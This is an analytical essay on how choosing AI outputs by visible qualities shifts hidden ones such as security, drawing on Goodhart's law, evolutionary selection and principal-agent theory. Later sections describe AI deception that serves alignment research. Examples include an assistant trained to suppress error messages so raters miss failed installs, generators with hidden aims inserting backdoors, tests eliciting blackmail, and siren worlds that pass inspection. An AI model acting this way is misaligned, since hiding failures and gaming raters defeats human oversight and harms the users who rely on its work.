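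Both of them had trouble with the published evidence. The review site Wirecutter had found little difference between one hose and two, but had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The official American efficiency rating does count the incoming hot air, but about 80% of its weight is on a test in which the outside air is only 3°F warmer than the inside air, so the incoming air adds little heat.

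Wentworth published his predictions before testing his single-hose air conditioner with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He expected the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature to be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and probably about twice as large. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports gains of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either man had predicted.

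He then pointed out that the room had stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. The machine therefore did not cause most of the gap he had planned to measure. He recalculated the cooling relative to the room's temperature with the machine off, and found that two hoses cooled the room about twice as much as one.

| What is compared | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
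|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to outdoors, low fan (planned) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Gap to outdoors, high fan (planned) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Cooling relative to the room with the machine off, high fan (Wentworth's reanalysis) | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | About double |
| Gap to outdoors minus the 13.1°F gap with the machine off, high fan (a commenter) | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | About 60% |
| The same, low fan (a commenter) | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | About 30% |

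Wentworth chose the new measure after seeing the results, and warned readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. Commenters pointed out that he had run the machine-off test in the evening, when it was cooler outside, which made both cooling figures look smaller and the ratio between them larger. The last two rows of the table allow for this. Another commenter noted that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature. Wentworth's runs, which he fitted around his meetings, were much shorter.

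Christiano did not think the experiment should change anybody's mind much. He at first kept his estimate of a 25–30% loss, then raised it to 35–40% because the incoming air is also humid and the machine has to dry it. At that loss, two hoses give 54–67% more cooling, so the two had moved closer together on the physics. The planned measure was poor because it counted coolness that was there anyway as the machine's effect, but the data are too rough to choose between 30% and double.

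Wentworth tested an air conditioner, but the claim was about buyers, so these numbers don't settle the original question. The size of the fault matters, since nobody would pay much to fix a tiny one, but buyers could still know about a large one and accept it. Wentworth argued that they wouldn't accept it, because a hose sells for about $20 and the machine for $300–500. Commenters replied that a proper two-hose machine also needs another fan and more internal ducts, makes more noise, and takes up more of the window. If so, a buyer who turns down the second hose may be objecting to any of those.

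The limited evidence about buyers points both ways. One commenter knew about the fault but bought a single-hose machine anyway because it was cheaper, had only one hose to reattach after each daily move, and was available on a hot day when they were ready to spend the money. Another paid extra for an efficient window unit only because it was quiet, assuming the efficiency claims were exaggerated. It saved more than $15 a month, and the commenter would have given efficiency more priority if they had known. The first buyer perceived the attribute but valued it less than convenience, while the second valued it but had underestimated it.

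A third commenter searched a large Dutch online shop and found that only 3 of 694 air conditioner models had two hoses. The commenter took this as strong evidence that the market gives people what they need, since the Dutch use air conditioners for only a few days a year. But the shop's selection would look the same if Dutch buyers had never heard of the problem with single-hose models. Sales figures record choices, so, like the owner's choice of program A, they don't show whether people didn't value an attribute or didn't perceive it.

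Manufacturers' opinions are somewhat better evidence. According to *Preregistration*, some manufacturers told the American government that single-hose machines might not survive in the market if ratings fully counted the incoming hot air. This suggests that they expected buyers to care, although they may also have feared failing a legal minimum. A shop could easily test the effect of disclosure directly by showing a random half of its customers how much cooling each machine loses to incoming air, then comparing what the two halves buy.

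### When more information helps

If the owner would reject program A on learning about the security hole, the solution is to tell them. If the owner wouldn't care, telling them won't change their choice, and it may not need to change. Someone who runs an air conditioner for one week a year can sensibly ignore its efficiency. The shop is a harder case because a break-in would also expose the addresses of its customers, who didn't choose the program. Protecting them from an indifferent owner takes a rule or the threat of a lawsuit.

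Mistaking either case for the other does harm. A regulator who mistakes indifferent buyers for uninformed ones will add labels that nobody uses and that may crowd out useful ones. A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices can make the opposite mistake and assume that raters who miss security holes don't care about them, since both kinds of rater produce the same reward model. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI system acting on such a mistake could produce very bad outcomes for the people it learned from.

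Alignment researchers were arguing about hoses for this reason too. Wentworth's larger concern was that people might leave fatal problems in AI systems unfixed because hardly anybody notices them. Making faults a little more visible and relying on existing institutions is a reasonable plan if people usually notice serious problems. Otherwise, the researchers may be missing the main problems too. A disclosure test cannot settle which is the case, because somebody has to know about a fault before they can disclose it.

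## How choosing on visible attributes also shifts hidden ones

If nobody tells the shop owner about the security hole, security doesn't influence which program the owner picks. But choosing on other attributes can still shift a hidden one like security far from the average for programs from that AI system.

*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used in 1984 to explain this. The toy has four platforms, each with smaller holes than the one above. A child puts in balls of different sizes and colours and shakes it. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be green. The toy selects for smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. There is also selection of green balls, but not selection for greenness, since a small red ball would fall just as well.

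Writing about evolution in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), Sober says there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. The premise that a choice does not select for an attribute that makes no difference to it is therefore true by definition. But it doesn't imply that the attribute stays the same. In the toy, for example, every ball at the bottom is green even though greenness made no difference to the sorting.

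Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that the distinction fails when two traits always occur together. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and every animal whose heart does one has a heart that does the other. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection, which has no mind, therefore cannot have favoured pumping over thumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that the question is about causes and an experiment can settle it. An experimenter could muffle the sound and see whether the animal still thrives, then let the heart thump without pumping. The thought experiment of closing the hole in program A works the same way.

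Luque instead objects that natural selection need not filter anything out. On an island with plenty of food, birds that digest faster can leave more offspring even if no bird dies or fails to breed. Best of k does filter, so the toy fits it well. Choosing a program never makes it safer, just as shaking the toy never makes a ball smaller. The toy fits less well with approval training, in which developers make some kinds of output more common.

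### Correlated traits in birds and livestock

Biologists needed a way to measure how much a trait changes because of selection on other traits. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, supplied one. For two traits x and y, the change in the average of y among the survivors is

β_y · Var(y) + β_x · Cov(x, y)

where each β measures how strongly a trait affects survival when the other is held fixed. The first term is direct selection on y. The second is the change that y undergoes because it varies together with x. If y has no effect on survival, the first term is zero and the second need not be.

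CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* applies the method to finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. A drought in 1977 killed most of the birds. The finches ate the small seeds first, so those still alive had to crack large ones. The survivors were larger in every measured trait, including beak length. But the analysis found that selection had acted mainly on body weight and beak depth, with no evidence that it acted on beak length. The survivors may have had longer beaks only because deeper beaks tend to be longer. An unmeasured trait could still account for part of the result, although separate evidence that deep beaks crack larger seeds supports the finding about beak depth.

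The finches that survived had longer beaks on average, but that alone doesn't mean long beaks helped them survive. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that measuring how a trait varies with reproductive success captures both direct and indirect selection but cannot separate them. Similarly, if the programs that owners choose are safer than average, that doesn't show that the owners could judge security.

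Animal breeders use this effect deliberately. When breeding for one trait changes another in the next generation, they call the change a correlated response. According to *Lecture 6*, a set of teaching notes on selection, breeding for a second trait can improve the first more than breeding for the first directly, for example when the first is hard to measure precisely and the two are closely linked genetically. The comparison can still apply to programs, which have no offspring, because selection happens within a generation and biologists can study it separately from inheritance, as Svensson (2023) stresses in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*.

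### The best-of-k formula

Suppose each program has a visible score x, which is how good it looks to the owner, and a hidden attribute y, which is how well it would withstand an attack. Measure both in standard deviations from the average of all the programs the generator might produce. If x and y are jointly normal (roughly, each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus noise) with correlation ρ, then

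y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · z

where z is the part of security that has nothing to do with looks. It is a normal variable with an average of zero, independent of x.

The owner looks at k programs and picks the one with the highest x. Since z had no influence on which program that was, its average in the chosen program is still zero. The average y of the chosen program is therefore ρ times the average of the highest x. Converted back to the original units, this is

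μ + ρ · σ · m

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of y in the pool, and m is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give this proof, and their simulations matched it to within 0.011 standard deviations.

The table shows how far the choice moves the hidden attribute, in standard deviations of y.

| Number of proposals | Expected maximum (m) | ρ = +0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
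|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.46 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

Suppose an attacker would need 100 hours on average to break into one of these programs, with a standard deviation of 20 hours. An owner who picks the best-looking of ten gets a program that takes 109 hours to break into on average if ρ is +0.3, 100 hours if it is zero, and 91 hours if it is −0.3. The owner knows nothing about security and behaves identically in all three cases, so a choice can change an attribute that the owner cannot select on.

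These are averages, and a single choice can easily have the opposite effect. With ρ at +0.3, the program chosen from ten is safer than the generator's average about 68% of the time, and with ρ at −0.3, it is safer about 32% of the time.

Choosing on looks is also an inefficient way to get security. An owner who could see y directly would get 131 hours instead of 109 when choosing among ten programs. With a correlation of 0.3, the owner would have to compare the looks of about 21 programs to gain as much security as an expert gains by comparing the security of two.

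The formula also makes the third premise, that the value of an unseen attribute comes from the generator, more precise. The average, the spread and the correlation all belong to the generator's pool of proposals. The owner decides how many proposals to look at and has some say over what goes into x, for instance by testing speed as well as reading the list on the screen. So the owner's choice affects security, but the pool determines how much each extra proposal changes it and in which direction. The owner also can't find ρ just by looking at the proposals, because that requires measuring y. Somebody would have to examine the security of a sample of programs and compare it with how good they look.

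### Why the correlation can be positive or negative

Visible and hidden quality tend to rise together when both depend on general competence. A programmer who writes a clear, correct list is probably more likely than average to know about dangerous file formats. But when both draw on the same limited resource, one tends to fall as the other rises. For example, female fruit flies that lay many eggs early in life tend to lay fewer later. Similarly, an AI system with a limit on how much it can write may use that space on the screen layout and leave out the checks on uploaded files.

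Both can happen in one pool. Let c be competence, which raises both qualities, and t the effort moved from hidden quality to visible quality. If x = c + t and y = c − t, and c and t are independent, then

ρ = (Var(c) − Var(t)) / (Var(c) + Var(t))

The sign of ρ depends on which of the two varies more between proposals. ρ is +0.3 if competence accounts for 65% of the variance and −0.3 if it accounts for 35%.

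So the same check by the same owner can improve security with one pool and harm it with another. Cursor's command sends a task to several models, and if some are much better at programming than others, competence varies a lot and ρ is probably positive. Ten attempts by a single model differ less in competence, so trade-offs may matter more. On two models, the choices made by Kadam's automatic picker became less correct as it had more samples to choose from, and the correlation there may have been negative. Training can also lower ρ if it teaches a generator to concentrate on the attributes the selector can see.

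### Goodhart's law

People often summarise Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high measure also chooses favourable noise.
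- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention breaks its connection with the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the fact that others rely on the measure.

The regressional form is already in the best-of-k formula. The best-looking of ten programs looks 1.54 standard deviations better than average, but with a correlation of 0.3 it is only 0.46 better in security. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat, since a selector can use probability theory to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both claims are right, because an owner who discounts the score correctly won't be disappointed but still won't get the missing security. As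 long as ρ is positive, this form makes the gain smaller than it looks but doesn't turn it into a loss.

The causal form is easy to confuse with ordinary selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with answer length, which is correlated with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting on its scores would then yield longer answers that are no better. But if the answers in a pool differ in how informative they are, picking the longest does improve quality on average, because the formula requires only a correlation, whatever its cause. The gain disappears if all the answers are equally informative, or if somebody tells the generator to write more. Manheim and Garrabrant accordingly reserve the causal form for interventions.

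### When the correlation breaks down at the extremes

In the extremal form, a correlation that holds for ordinary proposals fails for exceptional ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Even someone who had learned the first relationship perfectly would mispredict the wind above that layer. Similarly, ordinary programs that load a file quickly may tend to be well written, but the quickest of a thousand may be quick because it skips the safety checks.

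Reddy M and Karmakar produced a breakdown of this kind with very short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A simple scorer rated each program by its length and which operations it contained, without running it. The true score was the share of eight test cases the program got right. A program picked at random scored 0.079. As the scorer chose from more candidates, its rating of the winner kept rising, but the winner's true score peaked at around 512 candidates. By 2,048, the true score had dropped to 0.104, which was still slightly better than random, but most of the earlier gain was gone. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.831.

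They then repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs. This time the simple scorer's choices levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. A more sophisticated scorer's choices were still improving at 4,096. So a collapse is possible but not inevitable, and a better judge can at least postpone it.

The formula was less reliable here than in the simulations. The simple scorer had a correlation of about 0.5 with the truth, but its choices from 4,096 programs earned only 32% as much as the best available. The formula was less reliable partly because picking a winner uses only the order of the scores, while an ordinary correlation also depends on their size. When Reddy M and Karmakar used a rank correlation instead, their median error in predicting how well AI judges would choose among real programs was about 4%. In the experiment with 10 billion programs,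 the error using ranks was larger, at about 14 percentage points.

Whether stricter selection stops helping depends largely on how often the selector makes enormous mistakes. If the visible score is the hidden value plus an error, an extremely high score requires an extremely high value, a large error, or some of both. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so huge ones are rare enough that a very high score is still good evidence of high value. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly as they get larger, so a very high score most likely comes from a huge error.

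Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for a selector who accepts only proposals that score above some threshold, assuming the error in the score is independent of the value. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected value of an accepted proposal without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the value, raising the threshold eventually makes accepted proposals no better, on average, than ones picked at random from the whole pool.

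El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and value among the top scorers only. With normal errors it approaches zero, but extremely slowly. With errors that follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed kind, it can become negative, so that being choosier makes things worse. For heavy-tailed errors they suggest a rough limit on how small a fraction of the pool to accept:

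√(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, a selector should take no less than about the top half. Taking only the top 10%, roughly as selective as picking the best of ten, would require a correlation of about 0.995, and few judgments of a program by its appearance can be that accurate. Selecting more strictly than the correlation supports gives worse results than selecting less strictly. Under the assumptions of Kwa and colleagues, though, even unlimited selection can at most lose what moderate selection had gained.

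Kwa and colleagues also looked at actual reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. The result for random strings of text was ambiguous. Both models are small and old, and a person's misjudgments may not follow the same distribution as a reward model's.

The assumption that errors are independent of value is a bigger weakness, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where errors depend on value and stricter selection does unlimited harm, even though the errors average zero at every level of value. This can happen when the worst proposals have the most heavy-tailed errors. For the shop owner, the most dangerous programs would then also be the most likely to look far better than they are, and stricter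 selection would mostly pick those programs.

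## How the generator's training objective sets the unseen attributes

The best-of-k formula takes the generator's pool of proposals as given, but training changes the pool. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much this can matter with an example. A generator has three possible answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one on a mixture of its actual acceptability and a spurious feature unrelated to quality.

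| Answer | How often the generator gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average acceptability is 0.743. Score and acceptability correlate at about 0.88 across the pool, so the score looks trustworthy. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers raises the average to 0.81, because the third answer, which has the highest score but an acceptability of only 0.4, appears in just 18% of batches of ten. But if developers fully train the generator to maximize the score, it gives the third answer every time, and average acceptability drops to 0.4. A selector would have to pick from about a hundred answers per request to do nearly as badly (0.47).

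If the generator determines the value of an unseen attribute, an owner who always makes the same checks should get different values from generators with different training. The table lists what to expect from four kinds of generator.

| Generator | What fills the attributes the owner cannot see | The shop's program |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates human work | The habits of the people it copies | About as secure as an ordinary programmer's |
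| Has had approval training | Whatever helps the ratings | Insecure, if security takes effort away from things that raters notice |
| Learned from long-run outcomes | Whatever helps the measured outcome | Secure if break-ins hurt the outcome, but perhaps very hard to replace |
| Has aims of its own | Whatever serves those aims and passes inspection | Possibly contains a secret way in |

Real systems mix these training objectives. The standard training process, for example, combines imitation with approval training. Some hidden attributes also depend on the outside world. A generator can't control whether a hosting company will go bankrupt next year, but it may affect whether the shop's program relies on that company.

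### Imitating human work

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes between objectives that evaluate an AI system's actions directly, as imitation does, and objectives that evaluate only the outcome. A generator that imitates programmers learns from their code, including the parts that customers never see. If most of those programmers read uploaded files safely, the generator usually will too, even though no customer rewarded it for that.

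A generator trained to imitate examples copies careless habits as readily as careful ones. If the examples come from another AI system, it may also pick up traits that nobody can find by reading the examples, as in subliminal learning. Imitation therefore makes the unseen attributes of its proposals similar to those of ordinary work, which is reassuring only if that standard is good enough.

Developers also want AI to do things that people don't know how to do, which gives them a strong reason to go beyond imitation. For example, an AI system has no human cure for cancer to copy, but as Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to do so.

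### Ten units of effort

Suppose a generator has ten units of effort for each program. It spends v units on visible polish and r units on unseen robustness, such as security and speed with large files. The program's true value to the owner is

√v + √r

Because of the square roots, the first few units spent on either quality add the most value. An even split gives the highest possible value, 2√5, or about 4.47. If training rewards only √v, the generator puts all ten units into polish, and the true value is √10, or about 3.16.

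Now suppose raters notice robustness a little, so that training rewards √v + w√r for some weight w between 0 and 1. At the best split for that objective, moving a tiny amount of effort from one quality to the other leaves the score unchanged. This requires

1/(2√v) = w/(2√r)

and therefore r = w²v.

| How the generator splits its effort | Polish | Robustness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ignores robustness (w = 0) | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
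| w = 0.1 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 3.46 |
| w = 0.3 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 3.94 |
| w = 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Full weight (w = 1) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Imitation of programmers who split their effort 6 to 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |

At a weight of 0.3, robustness gets only 8% of the effort, but the program recovers 59% of the value it lost when training ignored robustness. Making a hidden quality slightly visible to raters can therefore be worthwhile.

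A more capable generator might also make up for neglecting robustness. If it has 20 units and puts them all into polish, the true value is √20, which is again 4.47. An owner might sensibly prefer that program to an ordinary one with an even split.

This works only if polish can substitute for robustness. If the program needs both, its value might instead be √(v × r). Putting the whole budget into polish then gives a value of zero, however large the budget. With ten units, a weight of 0.3 gives 2.75, and an even split gives 5. A system that handles payments is probably closer to this case, since a pleasant screen doesn't make up for a theft.

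### Objectives that leave something out

The ten-unit example is a simple case of a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes that people care about, and make these assumptions:

- People prefer more of each attribute, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The AI system's objective counts only some of the L attributes, and rewards more of each one it counts.
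- The system pushes this objective as high as the resources allow.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If such an attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This is why robustness falls to zero in the ten-unit example.

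The final state could still be better than the starting one, so they looked for conditions that guarantee harm. Let U(s) be the value of state s to people and C(s) its cost, where only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are affordable. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is unaffordable or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete objective is dangerous in a particular sense. For any u, however low, full optimisation drives people's utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

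Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising revenue and engagement quality alone gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the run they plot, overall value rises at first and then falls. It ends below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the objective. A designer who checked only the early results would have thought the objective was working.

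Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. In one of his examples, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers the world's value, x + y, from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. In the second case, the objective improves the world even though it ignores beauty.

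Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives can do damage in such a world too. He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The owner of a secure program can apply it by asking whether any amount of polish would make up for having no security at all.

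The assumption that every attribute uses up resources also matters. If the same careful programming produces both a clear screen and safe file handling, the generator gains nothing by giving up security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is avoidable if the AI system leaves the omitted attributes as they are, or if people revise the objective often enough and the system doesn't waste resources. Both remedies change the generator and are hard to apply to attributes that nobody can measure.

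An objective that includes every attribute can still cause harm if it weights them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that value everything people value, but in the wrong proportions. A restaurant's AI system might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that a wrongly weighted objective can drive value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state is that bad. They show that harmful objectives of this kind exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

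### Workers paid for some of their tasks

Employers have a similar problem, and economists have studied it for longer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better because teachers paid by test scores would neglect what the tests didn't measure, including curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

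Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the opponents are right. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, that the two tasks are equally tiring, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. With a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how the work is divided, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, he puts all his effort into being punctual and the job is worthless, so the best bonus is zero.

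This may be why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. Commercial construction contracts often do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better than homeowners can.

The result changes if the two tasks help each other. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

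B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ shows how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. C₂₂ shows how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete, and the best rate is zero. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5, work on one makes the other easier, and the best rate is 2.

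Rewarding a generator for what raters can see may improve the work they can't see or make it worse, depending on whether the two compete for the generator's effort.

The comparison with workers is limited because employees care about more than pay. A teacher may care about pupils' curiosity whatever the contract says, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage relies on this kind of motivation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people naturally count their community's disapproval against an action, and that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same. A generator may pick up some of these norms by imitating people. If it does, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is for training to leave those habits unchanged where nobody can rate the results.

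### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may care about security and speed but see only a summary of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case. In its model, the rater sees part of the record, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

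Let J be the true value of a behaviour, J_obs its value as it appears to the rater, and Δ the difference, J_obs − J. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the consequence as an inequality. If the trained behaviour looks best but isn't, then

Δ(trained) − Δ(best) ≥ J(best) − J(trained)

Suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 but looks to the rater like 8, while the trained behaviour is worth 7 but looks like 9. The trained behaviour is worse by 3, but it wins because the rater underrates the best behaviour by 2 and overrates the trained one by 2, a difference of 4 in its favour. A worse behaviour can win only if the rater's errors favour it by at least the difference in true worth.

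The errors can become more favourable in two ways, and Lang and colleagues name a failure after each. Both compare the trained behaviour with a truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the trained behaviour more, on average, and it looks better.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the trained behaviour less, on average, but its true value is lower.

They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a behaviour that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these, compared with any truly best behaviour that doesn't look best. Deceptive inflation in this sense requires no intention to deceive.

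Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI assistant that installs software for graphics cards. The rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can attempt the installation normally, skip it, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer silence to an error message, so the assistant learns to suppress error messages.

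In the example of overjustification, the assistant installs NumPy, a programming package. A successful installation normally produces no message. The assistant can ask for a detailed log, but the user would rather not read one. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce the log anyway, giving up something the user values to avoid looking worse than it is.

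So training raters to be more suspicious can replace hidden errors with tedious logs. Lang and colleagues instead changed the learning method, giving it an accurate model of the rater's beliefs. The new method learned the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF learned it in none. Some of the missing information was impossible to recover. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the method cannot infer from the ratings how the rater would feel about the suppression itself.

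*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies a mismatch that contributes to the problem. The reward model receives the full record of what the AI system did, but the person who rated it saw only part. When the reward model understands the visible part no better than the rater, the paper proposes training it on that part alone, so that it no longer treats the rater's guess about hidden events as a judgement of those events. These examples are deliberately simple, but Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on human approval taught language models to mislead raters.

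### Training on long-run outcomes

A developer could avoid raters by rewarding each program according to the shop's sales over the following year. A break-in would hurt sales, so training would favor secure programs even if nobody examined the code. In the ten-unit example, robustness would gain weight because it affects sales.

But sales also rise if the program makes it hard for customers to cancel an order, so this training rewards the generator for writing such a program. The program might also make the shop's records difficult to move to another system, so that the owner has to keep using it. Outcome training can improve a hidden attribute that the developer was worried about while worsening one that the developer never considered. Training on short-run results would remove some of these incentives, but it would also remove the incentive to prevent a slow leak.

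Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger increases with competence. In their example, a robot that knows nothing probably falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal, and nearly every such arrangement would be terrible for people. They prove that, under conditions like these, a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

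Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it did before. If it acts at random, it will probably achieve little, because even writing a change that the engineers accept takes skill. A very capable agent could find ways to score well that the designers never imagined. But Marklund and colleagues show that an agent with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable results.

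The proof assumes that the agent finds the best possible strategy for its objective and that the objective never changes, so it does not cover cases where engineers notice trouble early and revise the objective. Such revisions are least likely to work for hidden attributes, because their success depends on whether the trouble is visible before it becomes serious.

### Generators with aims of their own

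A generator might also end up with unintended aims, and it would then need the owner's approval only as a means to them. If seven units of polish are enough to beat the competing programs, the generator can put the other three toward its own aims and none toward robustness. The program is then worth √7, or about 2.65, to the owner, and less if those three units do harm.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic judges most current language models to be fairly well aligned, despite some problems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that tests designed to provoke misbehaviour have turned up blackmail, deception and cheating. The alignment researcher Jan Leike told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a generator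 has hidden aims, because it would have to do extra reasoning to conceal them. Hidden aims are still worth planning for, but there is little reason to assume that an ordinary coding assistant is secretly working against the shop.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, a superintelligent AI that has hidden its malice designs possible future worlds for people to inspect. It must honestly carry out whichever one they approve, so it can do harm only through the designs it offers. It therefore looks for a siren world, which seems irresistible on inspection but contains terrible things where people don't look.

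The people's checks and follow-up questions may be clever, but together they are much simpler than a whole world, so there is plenty of room to hide things. The world could also influence the people inspecting it. It might seem strange at first, then become more convincing the longer they study it, with a satisfying answer to each doubt.

Armstrong then drops the assumption of a malicious designer. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds even if nobody designs them, so a search through every possibility for the one that best passes inspection could find one by accident. It could also find a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspectors. Nobody has hidden any harm in such a world, but it may be terrible in every other respect. The ten-unit program that is all polish is a small version of a marketing world. A siren program would have a backdoor surrounded by code that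 looks especially careful.

Armstrong himself raises the objection that the easiest way to make a world look good may be to make it good. Making people happy might be simpler than making miserable people act happy, and a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its misery. Good worlds might therefore greatly outnumber siren worlds among those that pass inspection.

Armstrong accepts that this may be true of siren worlds, but says it doesn't address marketing worlds. He imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a visible measure of happiness. One looks after people who are independent and really happy. The other has puppets, and can make them do anything or appear to feel anything. The second should win, because really happy people don't spend all their time proving it. He recommends searching fewer worlds, or accepting one that is good enough.

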